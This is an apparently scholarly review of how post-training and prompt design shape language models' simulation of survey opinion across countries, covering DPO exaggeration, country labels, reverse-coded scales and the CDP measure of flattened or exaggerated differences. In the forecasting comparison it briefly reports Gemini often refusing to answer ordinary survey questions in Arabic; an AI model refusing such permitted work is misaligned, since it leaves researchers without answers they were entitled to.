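Preference training can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity, as Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. In the standard method, a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. The language model is then trained to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The size of the penalty is β. If a share *p* of people prefer reply A to reply B, the ideal result of this training is

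odds of A = starting odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β)

β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, a preference of 80 to 20 becomes odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Even a preference of 55 to 45 becomes about 7 to 1, so the model would give the majority's reply 88 per cent of the time. In theory, DPO reaches the same result without a separate reward model.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) proves that without any penalty, the model would always give the reply with the highest reward. A larger penalty reduces the exaggeration but preserves the starting model's bias. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines this problem. For example, if the starting model favours a reply by 4 to 1 and raters prefer it by 60 to 40, a penalty weight of β = 1 gives odds of 6 to 1, so the trained model would give that reply 86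 per cent of the time. Slocum and colleagues suggest separating the part of the penalty that keeps answers varied from the part that keeps them close to the starting model.

The formula helps explain why Ziaei's survey training concentrated the model's probability so strongly. That training used DPO with β = 0.05, and each pair contrasted a respondent's own answer with a different answer from someone else. If people split 60 to 40 between two answers, the optimal odds under the formula are 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to one. A short training run may not get that far, but it moves in that direction. Tulu 3's ordinary DPO stage, by contrast, slightly raised σ_r. The formula describes the replies people compared, and ordinary preference data may not include survey opinions at all.

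In a controlled experiment for *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics absent from the training data.

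The models also became worse at giving the other side's answer when told to, and often could no longer identify which answer belonged to that side. Reinforcement learning and DPO had the same two effects in the models Dierking and colleagues tested. If ordinary post-training has similar but smaller effects, telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country may not be enough to recover that country's views. But the researchers deliberately made the training one-sided, and they do not claim it resembles how commercial models are trained.

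The reward model influences which view this process favors. Yang tested seven openly available reward models on American survey questions and compared their scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched people better overall than others, but the order of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models (average rank correlation 0.67). The scores best matched the answers of Southerners with less formal education, and describing a group in the prompt did not remove the bias. Some of the match between scores and answers may only reflect how evenly a group's answers are split, the effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in language models.

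### How much of the base model's spread is real

Supervised fine-tuning lowered σ_r from 1.22 to 0.59, taking the model's answers from more varied than people's to less varied. At temperature 0, all the variation in the base model's answers came from differences between profiles, which explain only about a tenth of the variance among real respondents. The base model was also less accurate than always giving each question's most common answer, and its average error was larger than Tulu 3's after supervised fine-tuning (1.12 steps against 0.93). Much of its spread was therefore probably noise or overreaction to details in the profiles, rather than a realistic range of opinion.

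The change of prompt could also explain part of the drop. The base model received plain text to complete, while the Tulu models received a chat prompt telling them to answer exactly as the person would. Dierking and colleagues used the same prompts throughout training, so their results are better evidence that training alone can narrow answers.

All the prompts were in English, although many of the original respondents had answered in other languages. This could make the results worse for non-WEIRD countries, but the base model was also given the profiles in English and showed no gap between the groups. English prompts might still do more harm after post-training if most post-training examples are in English.

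Six questions are also too few to estimate the loss on surveys in general. The confidence intervals come from resampling the 71 country-question combinations, so they probably understate how much the result depends on which six questions were chosen. The profiles also include a score calculated partly from the respondents' own answers on homosexuality and on male political leaders. Without those two questions, Ziaei still found that survey training reduced the spread, with σ_r falling from 0.50 to 0.43.

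Grief-Albert and colleagues provide better evidence that base models contain real information about disagreement. They compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey of Americans. The models wrote free-text replies as members of the general public or of one of six groups, such as Democrats or Protestants, and another language model sorted the replies into the survey's answer options. The base models came closer to the real distributions than the post-trained versions in every comparison. They also came closer than an equal split across the options in 20 of 21 cases by W1, but in only 11 by total variation. They tended to put answers near the right part of the scale without getting the exact shares right.

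A model that always favoured the middle options could also do well on W1, so that result alone does not show that the base models had learned about particular groups. However, they also reproduced much of the pattern of which groups agree and which do not. The correlation between the simulated and real distances among the six groups was 0.61 to 0.75 for the base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained ones. Base models made the groups about 30 per cent too similar, while post-trained models made them about twice as different as they are. When asked to state percentages instead, the post-trained versions of the two larger models were more accurate than the base models. At least in those two, post-training had not erased what the models had learned about American opinion, although their replies reflected less of it.

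## What a country's name in the prompt changes

Most researchers can't change a commercial model's training, but they can change its prompt, and the simplest way to simulate a country is to name it there. Many studies also add details such as age, education and income, assuming that a fuller profile produces a more realistic respondent. Wang (2026) tested how much the country label contributes compared with the rest of the profile in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, where "silicon sampling" means using a model's answers in place of survey respondents'.

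The benchmark is the eleventh round of the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. Wang drew 685 respondents from each country and chose 42 questions on topics such as trust in the police, immigration, happiness and gay rights. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, were given a profile of each respondent, written in English with up to 20 details, and answered every question with a single number. Most of the detailed tests used Qwen, instructed to answer as the person described.

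To score a question, Wang averaged the simulated answers within each country and correlated the 30 averages with the real ones. The correlation is 1 if the simulated averages rise in a straight line with the real ones, 0 if the two have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. These are the medians over the 42 questions:

| Details in the profile | Median correlation |
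|---|---|
| Age and gender | −0.03 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Age, gender and country | 0.52 |
| All 20 details | 0.44 |
| All details except region | 0.42 |
| All details except region and country | 0.34 |

Age and gender gave the model almost no information for telling countries apart. Adding the country's name produced all of the gain, and no richer profile consistently improved on it. Two identical runs differed by 0.06 on a typical question, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be chance.

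Naming the country adds less to a full profile because the other details already contain clues to it. With the country and region removed from the profile, a simple classifier could still identify the country 29 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent by guessing. The clues came mostly from the descriptions of education, marital status and main activity.

Wang also labelled every respondent with a wrong country. On the 29 questions whose numbers run in the same direction as their wording, the median correlation with the respondents' own countries was 0.56 with the right label, 0.40 with no label and 0.34 with a wrong one. The lower correlation with a wrong label suggests that the model used the label, but the drop from no label to a wrong one is only just large enough to rule out chance.

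Wang concludes that the country label sets an assumption that details about the respondent do not change. The test with wrong labels supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because the simulated averages matched the respondents' own countries about as well as they matched the countries named in the prompt. The real averages of those two sets of countries were almost unrelated, so if the label alone had determined the answers, the match with the respondents' own countries would have been close to zero. The other details must have pulled the averages towards the real country. They add little when the label is right, perhaps because they suggest the same country.

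### Rankings that run backwards

Most of Wang's prompts gave the answer scale only as a range of numbers, such as "Scale: 1-5", whereas survey respondents see a card that explains the numbers. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, 1 means strong agreement and 5 means strong disagreement. A model that takes 5 to mean the most agreement will give tolerant countries the highest numbers, so its ranking will be reversed even if it has learned which countries are tolerant. Qwen's correlation was −0.82 on this question and 0.82 on trust in the police, where a higher number means more trust.

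Eleven of the 42 questions had negative correlations, and ten of those were reverse-coded, meaning that a higher number stands for less of what the question asks about. Adding the country label to an otherwise full profile raised the correlation on 27 of the 29 other questions but generally lowered it on the reverse-coded ones, raising it on only 1 of 13. This is what we would expect if the model had roughly the right associations but misread the scale.

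Wang tested this explanation by running 22 of the questions with and without the country label, and with and without words for the scale's endpoints. When the prompt named the endpoints, the label improved the correlation on every question that was not reverse-coded and on 8 of the 10 reverse-coded ones in the main analysis. With the full profile, the median correlation over the 22 questions rose from about 0.32 to 0.65. Llama showed the same pattern. The correlations in the table above come mostly from bare numeric scales, so they probably understate how well these models can rank countries.

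Two papers could therefore test the same model on the same questions and report opposite rankings because only one described the scale's endpoints in words. An overall score may not reveal this problem. When Wang pooled every country's average on every question, the correlation between human and model averages was 0.82. Much of that correlation comes from differences between questions, since both people and models tend to have higher averages on a scale from 0 to 10 than on a scale from 1 to 4.

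### Country averages without the people behind them

A model can rank countries correctly and still get their averages wrong. If the real averages in three countries are 3, 5 and 7 and the simulated ones are 6, 6.5 and 7, the correlation is perfect, but the first country's average is 3 points too high. Qwen made this kind of error across the 42 questions, where its averages were too high in all 30 countries, by amounts ranging from 0.36 points in Finland to 1.40 in Bulgaria. Its country averages also varied only 28 per cent as much as the real ones on a typical question, which is between-country flattening.

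A researcher who already has survey data from nearby countries can do better without a language model. Wang estimated each country's average from those of the other countries in its region. With all scales converted to run from 0 to 1, the median error was 0.056 for these regional estimates and 0.180 for Qwen with the full profile. The regional estimates were more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. Much of Qwen's error was a constant shift on each question. Removing that shift would cut its median error by 64 per cent, to about 0.064, which is still no better than the regional estimates.

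The neighbours' advantage in ranking is much less certain. Their median correlation was 0.55, close to the 0.52 that Qwen reached with the country's name alone. Naming the endpoints might well put the model ahead. A model could therefore still be useful for a rough ranking where nobody has surveyed comparable countries, but a researcher would need other evidence that it ranks countries well on that topic.

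Within a country, the simulated answers had almost no correlation with those of the people described, with a median of about 0.03. A regression on age, gender, education, income and left–right position reached 0.21. Wang fitted that regression to the survey answers, so a researcher without a survey could not use it, but it shows that the profiles contained information the model failed to use. Naming the endpoints raised the individual correlation on the 22 questions from 0.01 to 0.08.

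Larger models have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues asked models for single answers to World Values Survey questions, and every model was right less often than their baseline of real people with the same traits, by 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points. The gap was widest for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right 17.0 per cent of the time with one prompt, compared with 38.8 per cent for the baseline.

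The standard deviation of Qwen's answers within a country was 57 to 61 per cent of the human figure, depending on how Wang averaged the results. This exaggerates how much the simulated people differed from one another, because when Wang repeated a run with the same prompts, 95 per cent of the variation within countries was random variation between runs. A standard deviation at 60 per cent of the human figure corresponds to 36 per cent of the human variance. Stable differences between profiles made up only 5 per cent of that, or about 2 per cent of the human variance.

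### Four ways to mention a country

Wang's prompts for Qwen produced nearly the same results whether they told the model to be the person or to predict how the person would respond. The median correlation of country averages was 0.44 in both cases. Wording mattered more in Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, who tested four much larger models and gave them a country without a profile. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of country and language, such as Jordan in Arabic, Mexico in Spanish and Kenya in English. There were four framings:

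- **Language only.** The question appears in the country's survey language, with no country named.
- **User's country.** The prompt adds "I am from Jordan."
- **Persona.** The prompt adds "Answer as if you are from Jordan."
- **Forecast.** The prompt asks, "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"

Except in the English prompts, the researchers translated these sentences as well as the questions. The baseline was the model's answer to the same question in English with no country. They then calculated

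alignment = *d*(baseline answer, survey) − *d*(new answer, survey)

where *d* is a distance from 0 to 1, based on W1 for ordered answers and total variation for unordered ones. A positive score means that the framing brought the model closer to the survey.

| | Language only | User's country | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
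| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting worked best for three of the four models. It cut GPT-5.4's average distance from the survey by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini's score was slightly higher, but the researchers could extract an answer to only 79 per cent of its forecasting questions, largely because it often refused to answer in Arabic. All the prompts, including the forecasting ones, included an instruction to choose the option that "best matches your view" if unsure. That conflicts with a request to predict someone else's answer and may have weakened the forecasts.

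Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored almost the same with all three framings that named a country. Its answers moved an average of 0.150 from the baseline when the user gave a country and 0.209 when the prompt asked for a forecast, but the extra movement brought them no closer to the survey. The forecast prompt scored better than the persona prompt in only 7 of Claude's 13 country–language combinations, compared with all 13 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

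These scores compare a single answer with a whole distribution, so the possible gain depends on how united a country is. Suppose a model is asked whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, and its baseline answer is "not a moral issue". When a country is named, it correctly gives that country's most common answer. Switching to "unacceptable" for Pakistan reduces the total variation from 0.98 to 0.05, an alignment of 0.93. Switching to "acceptable" for Japan reduces it from 0.75 to 0.33, an alignment of 0.42. For Britain, the baseline is already the most common answer, so the best possible alignment is 0.

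The models forecast opinion better for some countries than for others. Jordan had the highest forecasting score with three of the models, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also did well. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 for Britain, 0.018 for Canada and 0.025 for the United States, and Qwen's forecasts for all three were worse than its baseline. Wedgwood and colleagues infer that models handle large, familiar contrasts better than fine distinctions between similar countries. That seems likely given Qwen's results, but part of the difference may come from how accurate the baseline already was and how much people in each country agree.

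Naming a country brought the largest gains on religion. GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen had forecasting scores between 0.175 and 0.187 in the category that covers religion and science, which was also Claude's clearest success. GPT-5.4 and Gemini also improved on work and the economy (0.111 and 0.130), and Qwen on gender and social inclusion (0.090). Questions about trust in institutions, fair elections and corruption improved least. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and failed to predict China's unusually high trust.

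Wang found the reverse for trust, with correlations near 0.80 for the police, parliament and the legal system. The two studies used different measures, but their choice of countries may explain more of the difference. Within Europe, trust in institutions tends to be higher in countries with a reputation for good government. A model that relied on that pattern would rank European countries well but give wrong estimates for China.

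Naming a country in the prompt can also move a model's answers further from those of the country's people. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with national scores on Hofstede's dimensions of culture. Telling the models to answer as people from a country reduced their total distance from the national scores by 22 per cent for India, 19 per cent for Japan, 17 per cent for China and 13 per cent for the United States. It increased the distance by 4 per cent for Iran and 14 per cent for France.

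### Chinese and American personas

A researcher can also try to evoke a country by writing the prompt in its language, with or without naming the country. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of prompt language and assigned nationality on ten Chinese and ten American models. The models rated how justifiable 19 actions from the World Values Survey are, such as divorce and corporal punishment, and completed a questionnaire on moral values. Each model answered in English and Chinese, and as an American, as a Chinese person and with no assigned nationality.

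The researchers compared the pattern of each model's average ratings with those of individual Americans and Chinese people. After removing any general tendency to give high or low ratings, they measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of ratings have the same pattern. Without a persona, all 20 models were closer to the Americans, by an average of 0.30 on the World Values Survey questions. Giving a model a persona of the respondents' nationality raised the similarity by only 0.038, and using their language raised it by 0.042. Whether the model came from a Chinese company also made little difference.

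On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese ratings were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. The models' ratings could therefore be closer to the Americans partly because the Americans agreed more with one another. But the difference in closeness was substantially larger for all 20 models than for the average Chinese ratings, so agreement among the Americans cannot explain all of it.

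Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, found that naming the user's country, as in "I am from India", changed the advice of all three models tested more than translating the prompt without naming the country. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, from users in ten countries. Two other language models rated how individualist the advice was. When the prompt already named the country, translating it made Claude's advice less individualist and Gemini's more so, and had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's.

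These results seem to conflict with *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, in which prompts in the national language usually brought models closer to the survey results. But that study asked models for percentages, while these three asked for single answers, ratings or advice. The prompt's language may affect how a model estimates a population's opinions more than how it answers for itself.

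Other parts of a persona can matter as much as nationality. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, gave Saudi and American personas to JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. The Saudi personas moved the answers in the expected direction, though less when the questions were in Arabic. Age moved the answers about as much as nationality did. This is compatible with Wang's results because age can have a large effect on each answer without separating countries, which all have old and young people.

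### Stereotype or the best available cue?

It may be sensible for a model given only a person's age, gender and country to rely on the country, which is the most informative of the three on many questions. But the model could be drawing on either survey results or national stereotypes. Wang's experiments do not distinguish between the two, because both would lead a model to rank countries correctly wherever the stereotypes are accurate. The difference matters most where opinion has changed or never matched the stereotype, which is also where researchers most need a survey.

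Wang leans towards the less favourable reading. A model that weighted each cue properly should not do worse when given more cues, yet adding socioeconomic details to country, age and gender lowered the correlation. Household income accounted for nearly all of the drop. But the profiles gave income as a decile, which the European Social Survey defines within each country, so it shows whether someone is rich by Polish or Swiss standards but almost nothing about whether Poles are poorer than the Swiss. A model could therefore blur the country averages by giving income too much weight, without relying on any stereotype.

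Wang also suggests that the models reproduce what people publicly say about a country better than what its residents say about themselves. The models did well on trust in institutions and happiness, which have a large literature, but got health, household income and personal safety backwards. But the questions they got backwards were all reverse-coded, so the bare numeric scale is the simpler explanation.

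Better evidence comes from questions where a country's reputation differs from its survey results. On sex between unmarried adults, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested matched Russia's conservative reputation rather than its survey results. Jeripity Venkata reports a similar case for Japan, which had the most individualist survey answers of the ten countries. All three models gave Japanese users advice that was more group-oriented than those answers, and the paper attributes this to outdated stereotypes. That may be right, but the same gap would appear if the models' advice varied too little between countries. The survey score also comes from a handful of questions about matters such as divorce and obedience, so it doesn't measure the same thing as how individualist a piece of advice is.

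Stereotypes are easier to see when a model gives reasons for its answer. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) gave four models personas from 110 countries and asked which emotion each persona would feel in 7,665 situations that real people had described. Every persona received the same situations, so any systematic difference came from the nationality. The models chose shame more often for personas from Asian and Pacific countries, and fear and joy more often for African ones. In one example, about a heated discussion with a spouse over a new house, Llama 3.2 chose shame for a Chinese persona, citing Confucian values of family unity, and anxiety about the relationship for an American one.

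The researchers also compared the models' choices with the emotions that people in 16 countries reported. The models' average accuracy was 0.85 to 0.98 for joy but 0.20 to 0.65 for shame. These figures don't show that nationality caused the errors, because a short description of a shameful event can read as one about guilt or anger in any country. The survey respondents also described different events, so we can't use their answers to tell whether Chinese people would really feel more shame about the argument over the house.

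In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) used two surveys of Americans to test more directly whether group differences come from the label or the person. Each prompt combined eight of a respondent's real answers with the demographic profile of someone else, chosen at random. They then grouped the simulated answers twice, once by the profile in the prompt and once by the respondent's true traits. The differences between groups followed the profile more than the true traits. Companies that sell simulated respondents often check them by confirming that known group differences appear, but a model can pass that check by reacting to the labels alone. Nobody has yet run the same test with countries and respondents' earlier answers, but Wang's European results suggest that a correct ranking of countries would be equally weak evidence about the people in them.

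## Differences between countries, exaggerated or erased

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, proposed a way to detect caricature by measuring exaggeration in what simulated people write. They gave GPT-4 personas based on race, gender, age or politics, not nationality, but their definition of caricature can apply to countries too.

By this definition, a caricature meets two conditions. The first is individuation, which means we can tell the text apart from what the model writes for an unspecified person. The second is exaggeration, which means the text dwells on the persona's typical traits at the expense of the topic. Individuation alone is not a fault, since groups do differ on some subjects.

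### Caricature in written text

GPT-4 wrote 100 texts for each pair of persona and topic, either as posts to an online forum or as answers in an interview. For comparison, the researchers also collected texts from prompts that gave the topic but said only "person", and from prompts that gave the persona but no topic.

To measure individuation, they turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They trained a classifier on 80 per cent of the texts to tell the persona's from the unspecified person's, then tested its accuracy on the rest, where guessing would be right half the time.

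To measure exaggeration, they picked out the words that were significantly more common in one comparison set than in the other. The embeddings of these words define an axis with the topic at one end and the persona at the other. If *s* is the average similarity of a set of texts to the persona's end,

exaggeration = (*s*(simulation) − *s*(topic only)) / (*s*(persona only) − *s*(topic only))

A score of 0 means the texts are as much about the topic as texts from an unspecified person, and a score of 1 means they read as if nobody had mentioned a topic.

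The classifier recognised every persona better than chance, and in the interviews its average accuracy was above 95 per cent for each one. Exaggeration varied more, and in the forum posts it was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health or relationships. When the topic was computers and electronics, for example, GPT-4's nonbinary personas wrote about identity and activism, while the unspecified person wrote about the devices. More specific topics reduced the exaggeration.

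A low score does not rule out stereotypes. GPT-4's simulation of a woman had one of the lower scores, yet one of the texts it produced praised her new vacuum cleaner. The method also uses no human writing. If real members of a group mention their identity more often than other people do, a faithful simulation would score above 0. We can't say that a model exaggerates the difference between two countries without knowing how large the real difference is.

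### Cultural Divergence Preservation

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, compare the differences between simulated countries with the differences between real ones. Their measure, CDP, takes four steps:

1. For each country *c* and question *q*, find the share of respondents who chose each answer. Call this distribution *p*(*c*, *q*).
2. Average the distributions for each question over all the countries, counting every country equally. This gives the centroid, *m*(*q*).
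3. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each country and the centroid, and average it over countries and questions. The result is the cultural divergence, CD.
4. Divide the simulated CD by the human CD and express the result as a percentage.

CD = average over *c* and *q* of JSD(*p*(*c*, *q*), *m*(*q*))

CDP = 100 × CD(simulated) / CD(human)

A CDP below 100 per cent means that the model flattens the differences between countries, and a CDP above 100 per cent means that it exaggerates them. CD compares each simulated country with the average of all the simulated countries instead of with the survey, so a researcher needs the survey only once, to calculate the human CD for a given set of countries and questions.

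The researchers checked that the measure responds as it should by distorting real survey data by a known amount. They took answers to six World Values Survey questions from Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States, and multiplied every country's deviation from the centroid by a factor. A factor of 0 makes all countries identical, and a factor of 1 leaves them unchanged.

| Deviations multiplied by | CDP | JSD from the real countries |
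|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.022 |
| 0.4 | 15% | 0.008 |
| 0.6 | 34% | 0.004 |
| 0.8 | 62% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 254% | 0.009 |

For comparison, the median JSD between language models' simulations and the same survey data was 0.235. Erasing every difference between the six countries therefore adds less than a tenth as much error as a typical model makes, which would be easy to overlook in an ordinary accuracy score.

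CDP changes roughly with the square of the deviations, so a score of 34 per cent can result from shrinking every country's deviation by about 40 per cent, rather than two thirds. A score of 400 per cent corresponds to deviations about twice as large as the real ones.

### Plain prompts exaggerate and detailed personas flatten

Chae and colleagues then tested four open models with three kinds of prompt, generating 300 simulated respondents per country for each combination of model and prompt. The plainest prompt described "an average human being" who was born and lives in the country. For the second, they assigned a one-line persona to the country and had a model expand it into a character with a name, age, appearance and personality. The most detailed prompt listed traits such as education, income, religion, core values and political leaning.

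These are the results for the six World Values Survey questions:

| Model | JSD, plain prompt | CDP, plain prompt | JSD, most detailed | CDP, most detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.402 | 289% | 0.339 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.297 | 461% | 0.133 | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.247 | 439% | 0.085 | 27% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.251 | 184% | 0.224 | 14% |

The same models filled in a 50-item personality questionnaire as people from Argentina, Australia and India. On this questionnaire, the plain prompt scored between 265 and 501 per cent, and the most detailed personas scored between 31 and 59 per cent. The expanded one-line personas scored between 44 and 99 per cent across both surveys.

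A researcher choosing a method by ordinary distance measures would usually pick the most detailed personas, which flattened the differences between countries most. These personas had the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) in six of the eight combinations of model and survey, and the lowest Wasserstein distance in seven. But even their best JSD, 0.085, was almost four times the 0.022 that the researcher would get by averaging the six countries' real distributions and using that average for every country.

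A CDP near 100 per cent does not guarantee accuracy either. Gemma's expanded personas scored 99 per cent on the World Values Survey, but their JSD from the real countries was 0.331. Opposite errors offset each other in the average. Australia and India were less than half as far from the centroid as they should have been, while Kenya was nearly twice as far as it should have been.

Random sampling also keeps CDP above zero, which makes the lowest scores hard to interpret. If three countries had identical opinions, spread over five answers, and 300 independent respondents were drawn from each, chance alone would produce a CD of roughly 0.0016. The human CD on the personality questionnaire is only 0.0047, so these identical countries could have a CDP as high as 34 per cent. Three of the four models scored 31 to 35 per cent on that questionnaire with the most detailed personas, so they may have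 reproduced no differences between countries at all. On the World Values Survey questions, the same calculation gives about 8 per cent, so chance could account for roughly half of the lowest scores.

The flattening may be due more to how the researchers built the personas than to the models. They drew the traits in the most detailed personas from the same list for every country. A simulated Kenyan was therefore as likely as a simulated German to have a given religion, income or set of values, and only one line of each profile tied the persona to a place. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this. Drawing the traits from each country's census or survey data might have preserved much more of the difference between countries.

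CDP also does not measure the direction of differences between countries. If a model swapped the answers of Germany and Kenya, its CDP would still be 100 per cent. Because the Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores the order of answers, a shift towards "never justifiable" counts the same as an equal shift towards "always justifiable". The six questions cover respect for authority, happiness, trust, abortion, petitions and national pride, which is very few for conclusions about values in general, and all the prompts were in English.

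### One loss of disagreement, two opposite results

A model with no exaggerated beliefs about countries can still produce the plain prompt's high scores. This happens if it gets each country's most common answer right but leaves out the disagreement inside each country. The invented figures below show how this works for a yes-or-no question.

| Real shares of "yes" | Simulated shares of "yes" | Real CD | Simulated CD | CDP |
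|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 100% and 0% | 0.0073 | 0.311 | about 4,300% |
| 60% and 70% | 100% and 100% | 0.0020 | 0 | 0% |

In both rows, the model gives everyone in a country that country's most common answer. This exaggerates the difference between countries in the first row and erases it in the second. The countries in the first row have different majority answers, so a gap of 20 percentage points becomes one of 100, and the divergence is about 43 times the human value. In the second row, a majority in both countries answers "yes", so the gap of 10 points disappears.

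A milder loss of disagreement exaggerates the difference in both cases. If a model squares each share and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent, the first pair becomes 69 and 31 per cent, with a CDP of about 380 per cent. The second pair becomes 69 and 84 per cent, with a CDP of about 300 per cent. Both CDPs are within the range Chae and colleagues found for the plain prompt.

That prompt makes such a loss likely. Each country's 300 simulated respondents received the same text, which asked for an *average* person, so their answers could vary only through random sampling. Detailed personas have the model answer as 300 different people, which should spread the answers out and make countries overlap more. But Chae and colleagues do not report how much the answers varied within each country, so collapse is a likely explanation that has not been tested on these data.

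### An apparent conflict with the European results

Wang's European study seems to show the opposite. When the prompt gave only the country's name, the standard deviation of the simulated country averages was 0.22 times that of the real averages. Why would naming a country exaggerate the differences between countries in one study and shrink them in the other?

Wang compares averages, while CDP compares whole distributions, so the same simulated answers can understate the difference between two countries on Wang's measure and overstate it on CDP's. Suppose two countries average 4 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, with people in each spread over most of the scale. If a model answers 6 for everyone in the first country and 7 for everyone in the second, the gap between the averages shrinks from 3 points to 1. But the simulated distributions no longer overlap, so their divergence is 0.311, the highest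 possible for two countries.

We can estimate roughly whether this explains the conflict. For bell-shaped distributions that differ mainly in their averages,

CDP ≈ 100 × (spread of country averages, relative to human / spread within countries, relative to human)²

With the full profile, Wang's figures are 0.28 between countries and 0.57 to 0.61 within them, which gives a CDP of about 21 to 24 per cent. That would be flattening by either measure. It is also close to the most detailed personas' score on the World Values Survey, so the two studies agree fairly well for prompts with a lot of detail.

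The conflict remains only for prompts that give little more than a country's name. The spread between country averages is 0.22 of the real figure, so CDP would exceed 100 per cent only if the spread within countries were also below 0.22 of the human figure. That is possible, since respondents from the same country got identical prompts, but the range of 0.57 to 0.61 comes from the full profiles and doesn't show whether this happened.

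Several other differences could also explain the results:

| | Chae and colleagues | Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Plainest description | "An average human being" from the country | The country's name |
| Respondents per country | 300 invented ones | 685 from a real survey |
| Models | Gemma 3, Qwen3.5, Llama 2 | Mainly Qwen 2.5 |
| Questions | 6 on values, 50 on personality | 42, mostly on attitudes and well-being |
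| Countries | 6, one on each inhabited continent | 30, nearly all in Europe |

The choice of countries may matter a lot. Majorities probably differ more often between Kenya and Germany than between two European neighbours, and when majorities differ, collapse pushes the simulated countries further apart. A researcher could check by giving both plain prompts to the same models, with the same questions and countries, and reporting the averages, the spread within countries and the CDP.

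### Do models overweight what sets a group apart?

Psychologists and economists have a different explanation for why people's beliefs exaggerate group differences. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) observe in *Stereotypes* that people often judge a group by what distinguishes it from others. Many Americans think of Florida as full of old people, but only about 17 per cent of its residents are over 65, and more are between 19 and 44. People over 65 come to mind because their share is higher in Florida than in the rest of the country.

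Bordalo and colleagues call a trait representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the group with trait *i* and *r*ᵢ is the share in the comparison group, its representativeness is *p*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ. In one version of their model, people believe that the share is

*p*ᵢ × (*p*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ)^θ, rescaled so that the shares add up to 1

When θ is 0, beliefs are accurate. People overestimate distinctive traits more as θ increases. A stereotype formed this way contains some truth because it exaggerates a real difference. It also depends on the comparison group. In a laboratory experiment, participants' estimates for the same group of objects changed when researchers showed a different group next to it.

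Language models might have the same bias if they learned from text by people who think this way. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) had six models estimate the Democratic and Republican positions on ten questions from the American National Election Study, such as whether the government should provide health insurance. The researchers compared these estimates with where the parties' supporters placed themselves, and with other people's guesses.

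They measured the exaggeration by a number γ, defined for Republicans by

estimated average = real average + γ × (real Republican average − real Democratic average)

People's guesses had an average γ of 0.44, and the models' ranged from 0.59 to 1.66. If Republicans average 4.5 and Democrats 3.5 on a seven-point scale, people would place Republicans at 4.9, while the two models with the highest γ, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, would place them at about 6.2. Some of this exaggeration may arise because supporters placed themselves on the scale, whereas the models and the people guessing placed the party, whose leaders may hold stronger views than its voters. That difference cannot explain why the models exaggerated more than people did, since both answered the same question.

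But γ only shows that the estimated averages are too far apart, which could also happen if the models collapsed each party to its typical answer. Jeoung and colleagues tested whether the errors were larger when the extreme answers were more distinctive, with mixed results. On the election questions, the estimates for Democrats fitted the theory in all six models, but those for Republicans did not fit it in GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Most of the effects varied widely from question to question.

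To separate the two explanations, we need questions on which countries share a majority but differ in its size. Take the countries where 60 and 70 per cent say "yes", and suppose that each serves as the comparison group for the other:

| | "Yes" in Country A | "Yes" in Country B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Complete collapse | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Partial collapse (shares squared) | 69% | 84% | 15 points |
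| Representativeness (θ = 1) | 49% | 78% | 29 points |

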